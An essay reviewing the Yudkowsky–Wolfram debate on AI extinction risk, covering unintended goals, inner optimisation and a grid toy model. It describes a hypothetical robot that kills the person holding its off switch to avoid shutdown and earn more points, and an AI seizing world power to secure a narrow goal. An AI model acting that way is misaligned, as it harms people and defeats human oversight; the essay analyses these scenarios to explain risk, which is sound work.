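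Shapira is right that predicting something useful is much easier than simulating it in full. But if there is no shortcut for predicting the centre column of Rule 30, more intelligence won't help. Casado's remaining doubt was about predicting chaotic systems over long periods. Shapira asked what would stop an AI that could do everything else from taking over the Earth. That is a fair question, but it doesn't show that the AI could take over without such predictions.

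### What Wolfram doubted about minds and values

Wolfram also rejected the idea of a single scale of intelligence, saying he was good at some things and "pretty dumb" at others. Bill Benzon (2024), in *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk*, reports that Wolfram said he had long been used to computers smarter than himself, and that he regards the universe as smarter too. Yudkowsky's argument only requires AIs to be better than people at whatever decides a conflict between them, so it doesn't need a single scale. The comparison with the universe isn't reassuring either, because the danger Yudkowsky describes comes from systems that look for ways around obstacles. A storm may be too complex for anyone to predict, but it doesn't look for a way around a sea wall.

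They also disagreed about ethics. Yudkowsky said that the universe gets "a little darker" whenever someone is shot or dies of old age. Wolfram agreed "viscerally" but not scientifically, because he thought there was no abstract way to establish what ought to happen. He pointed out that some people would put the planet before humanity. *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms*, a post on LessWrong, quotes these exchanges and argues that claims about minds and values can be objectively true or false. A commenter answered more simply that public policy takes people's preferences as given, so nobody has to prove that extinction is objectively bad in order to want to prevent it.

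### Whether AIs would have goals, and where the goals would come from

According to the notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Wolfram's other main objection was that AI systems might not develop the goal-directed behaviour Yudkowsky fears. He suspected that talk of a machine "wanting" things was anthropomorphism. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* describes the conversation as improving when they turned to the more abstract idea of systems that steer toward particular outcomes. A chess program steers toward checkmate whether or not it wants anything. One commenter remembered Yudkowsky complaining near the end that he was reporting a forest fire while Wolfram asked for a definition of fire.

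Wolfram then worked out for himself how unwanted goals could arise. Developers train an AI by making many small adjustments that improve its score, and he suggested that accidental quirks of this process could lead to undesired behaviour later. Suppose developers train a robot to fetch a box that is always on the right during training. A robot that has learned to go right will score as well as one that has learned to find the box, until someone puts the box on the left.

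They spent about 14 minutes on inner optimisation, according to the show's chapter list. In this more serious version of the problem, training produces a system that searches for ways to reach a goal, but that goal only correlated with high scores in training. The usual comparison is to evolution, which selected people for having descendants, but they came to like sugar and invented contraception.

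By this stage, Wolfram thought an AI would probably have at least one goal nobody had intended, but he still doubted that such a goal would usually be lethal. He compared the range of possible goals to the range of possible mollusc shells, which seem to occur in nature in every shape, each finding some place in its environment.

But a low average risk doesn't make people safe. Suppose only one unintended goal in a hundred would lead a superintelligence to kill everyone. If developers built a hundred superintelligences with unrelated goals, the chance that at least one had a lethal goal would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If all hundred had the same goal, the chance would be 1%. Mollusc shells also don't compete to cover the whole seabed, whereas Yudkowsky expects most goals to be easier to achieve with more resources.

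### The box-pushing robot

Shapira has addressed the charge of anthropomorphism directly. Doom Debates' *Toy Model of the AI Control Problem* (2025) is a 25-minute episode about a very simple AI that helps someone push a box around a grid and ends up with a reason to want that person dead. A made-up grid of the same kind shows how this can happen:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
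| **Row 1** | robot | box | | hole |
| **Row 2** | | box | | hole |
| **Row 3** | | box | | person with off switch |

The robot moves one square at a time and pushes any box in front of it. It scores a point for each box that falls into a hole. The person wants only one box moved, and will switch the robot off as soon as the first one falls. A box pushed onto the person's square kills the person.

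The robot tries every possible sequence of moves in a model of the grid and picks the one with the highest score. If it looks two moves ahead, it compares 16 sequences. The best is to move right twice, which drops the top box into its hole for one point. The person, satisfied with the result, then switches the robot off.

If the robot looks fourteen moves ahead, it has about 268 million sequences to compare, which is easy for a modern computer. One of them goes as follows:

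1. Down, down, right, right. The bottom box hits the person.
2. Left, left, up, right, right. The middle box falls into its hole, for one point.
3. Left, left, up, right, right. The top box falls into its hole, for a second point.

No sequence that leaves the person alive can score more than one, so the robot chooses a sequence in which the person dies. Its program contains no hatred, no fear of death and no instruction to harm anyone. It differs from the harmless robot only in looking further ahead.

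This is a good answer to Wolfram's complaint about "wanting", but the example assumes much of what he doubted. The robot already has a fixed goal, an accurate model of the person and a thorough search, and Wolfram asked whether trained AIs would turn out like that. The result also depends on the scoring. If the robot got one point for moving at least one box and lost a little for each step, moving right twice would be the best plan however far ahead it looked. The episode's notes describe a drive to eliminate people as the default result of "any sufficiently powerful search algorithm", which is too broad.

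A commenter on *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* explained why a limited goal might still be dangerous outside a grid, using Yudkowsky's example of an AI told to copy a strawberry down to its cells. The work might take decades, and a nuclear war could ruin it, so the surest way to succeed might be to take over the world first. The post's author thought that disabling the nuclear weapons would be easier. The commenter replied that governments would build new ones from their uranium, and that stopping them reliably would take about as much power as ruling the world. The argument applies only to an AI that will do anything to be slightly more certain of success. The author, who already expects AI to kill everyone, admitted that they didn't understand why a useful AI would have to be like that.

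Shapira gave a better answer to Wolfram in his talk to Berlinski's group, though he was replying to a question about alignment. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that AIs never develop goals of their own and simply do what people ask, as Claude Code mostly does today. Each user would then be like a wizard giving orders to an immensely powerful genie, and many people would be giving conflicting orders at once. The goals in this scenario come from the users, so it doesn't matter whether training would have produced any. It remains unclear whether such AIs would be powerful enough to carry out the worst orders, and whether other people's AIs could stop them.

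### How two listeners heard the conversation

Benzon had expected the two men to talk past each other. He thought they sometimes did, but that they then worked hard to understand each other and managed to "find one another" by the fourth hour. The LessWrong author thought the conversation began to improve in the second hour. The chapter list fits both accounts, since a discussion of AI motivation starts after about an hour and 35 minutes and the long discussion of goals starts after about two hours and 50 minutes.

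Benzon was interested in what Wolfram and Yudkowsky said about computation as well as AI risk, and thought the best of the conversation would fit into about 2,000 words. The LessWrong author wanted to know why Yudkowsky is so sure of doom, and still didn't know after listening. Some commenters on the post were harsher, and one called Wolfram "deliberately obtuse". Another learned more from watching Wolfram meet the arguments for the first time than from hearing people repeat positions they already held.

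At the end, Wolfram told Yudkowsky to make his rough calculations more rigorous, because the two didn't share intuitions. The LessWrong author found this exasperating, since Yudkowsky had spent three hours trying to explain his. But the request was reasonable, because the discussion had reached the question of what share of possible goals would be lethal, and Wolfram had no reason to accept Yudkowsky's intuition about that over his own.
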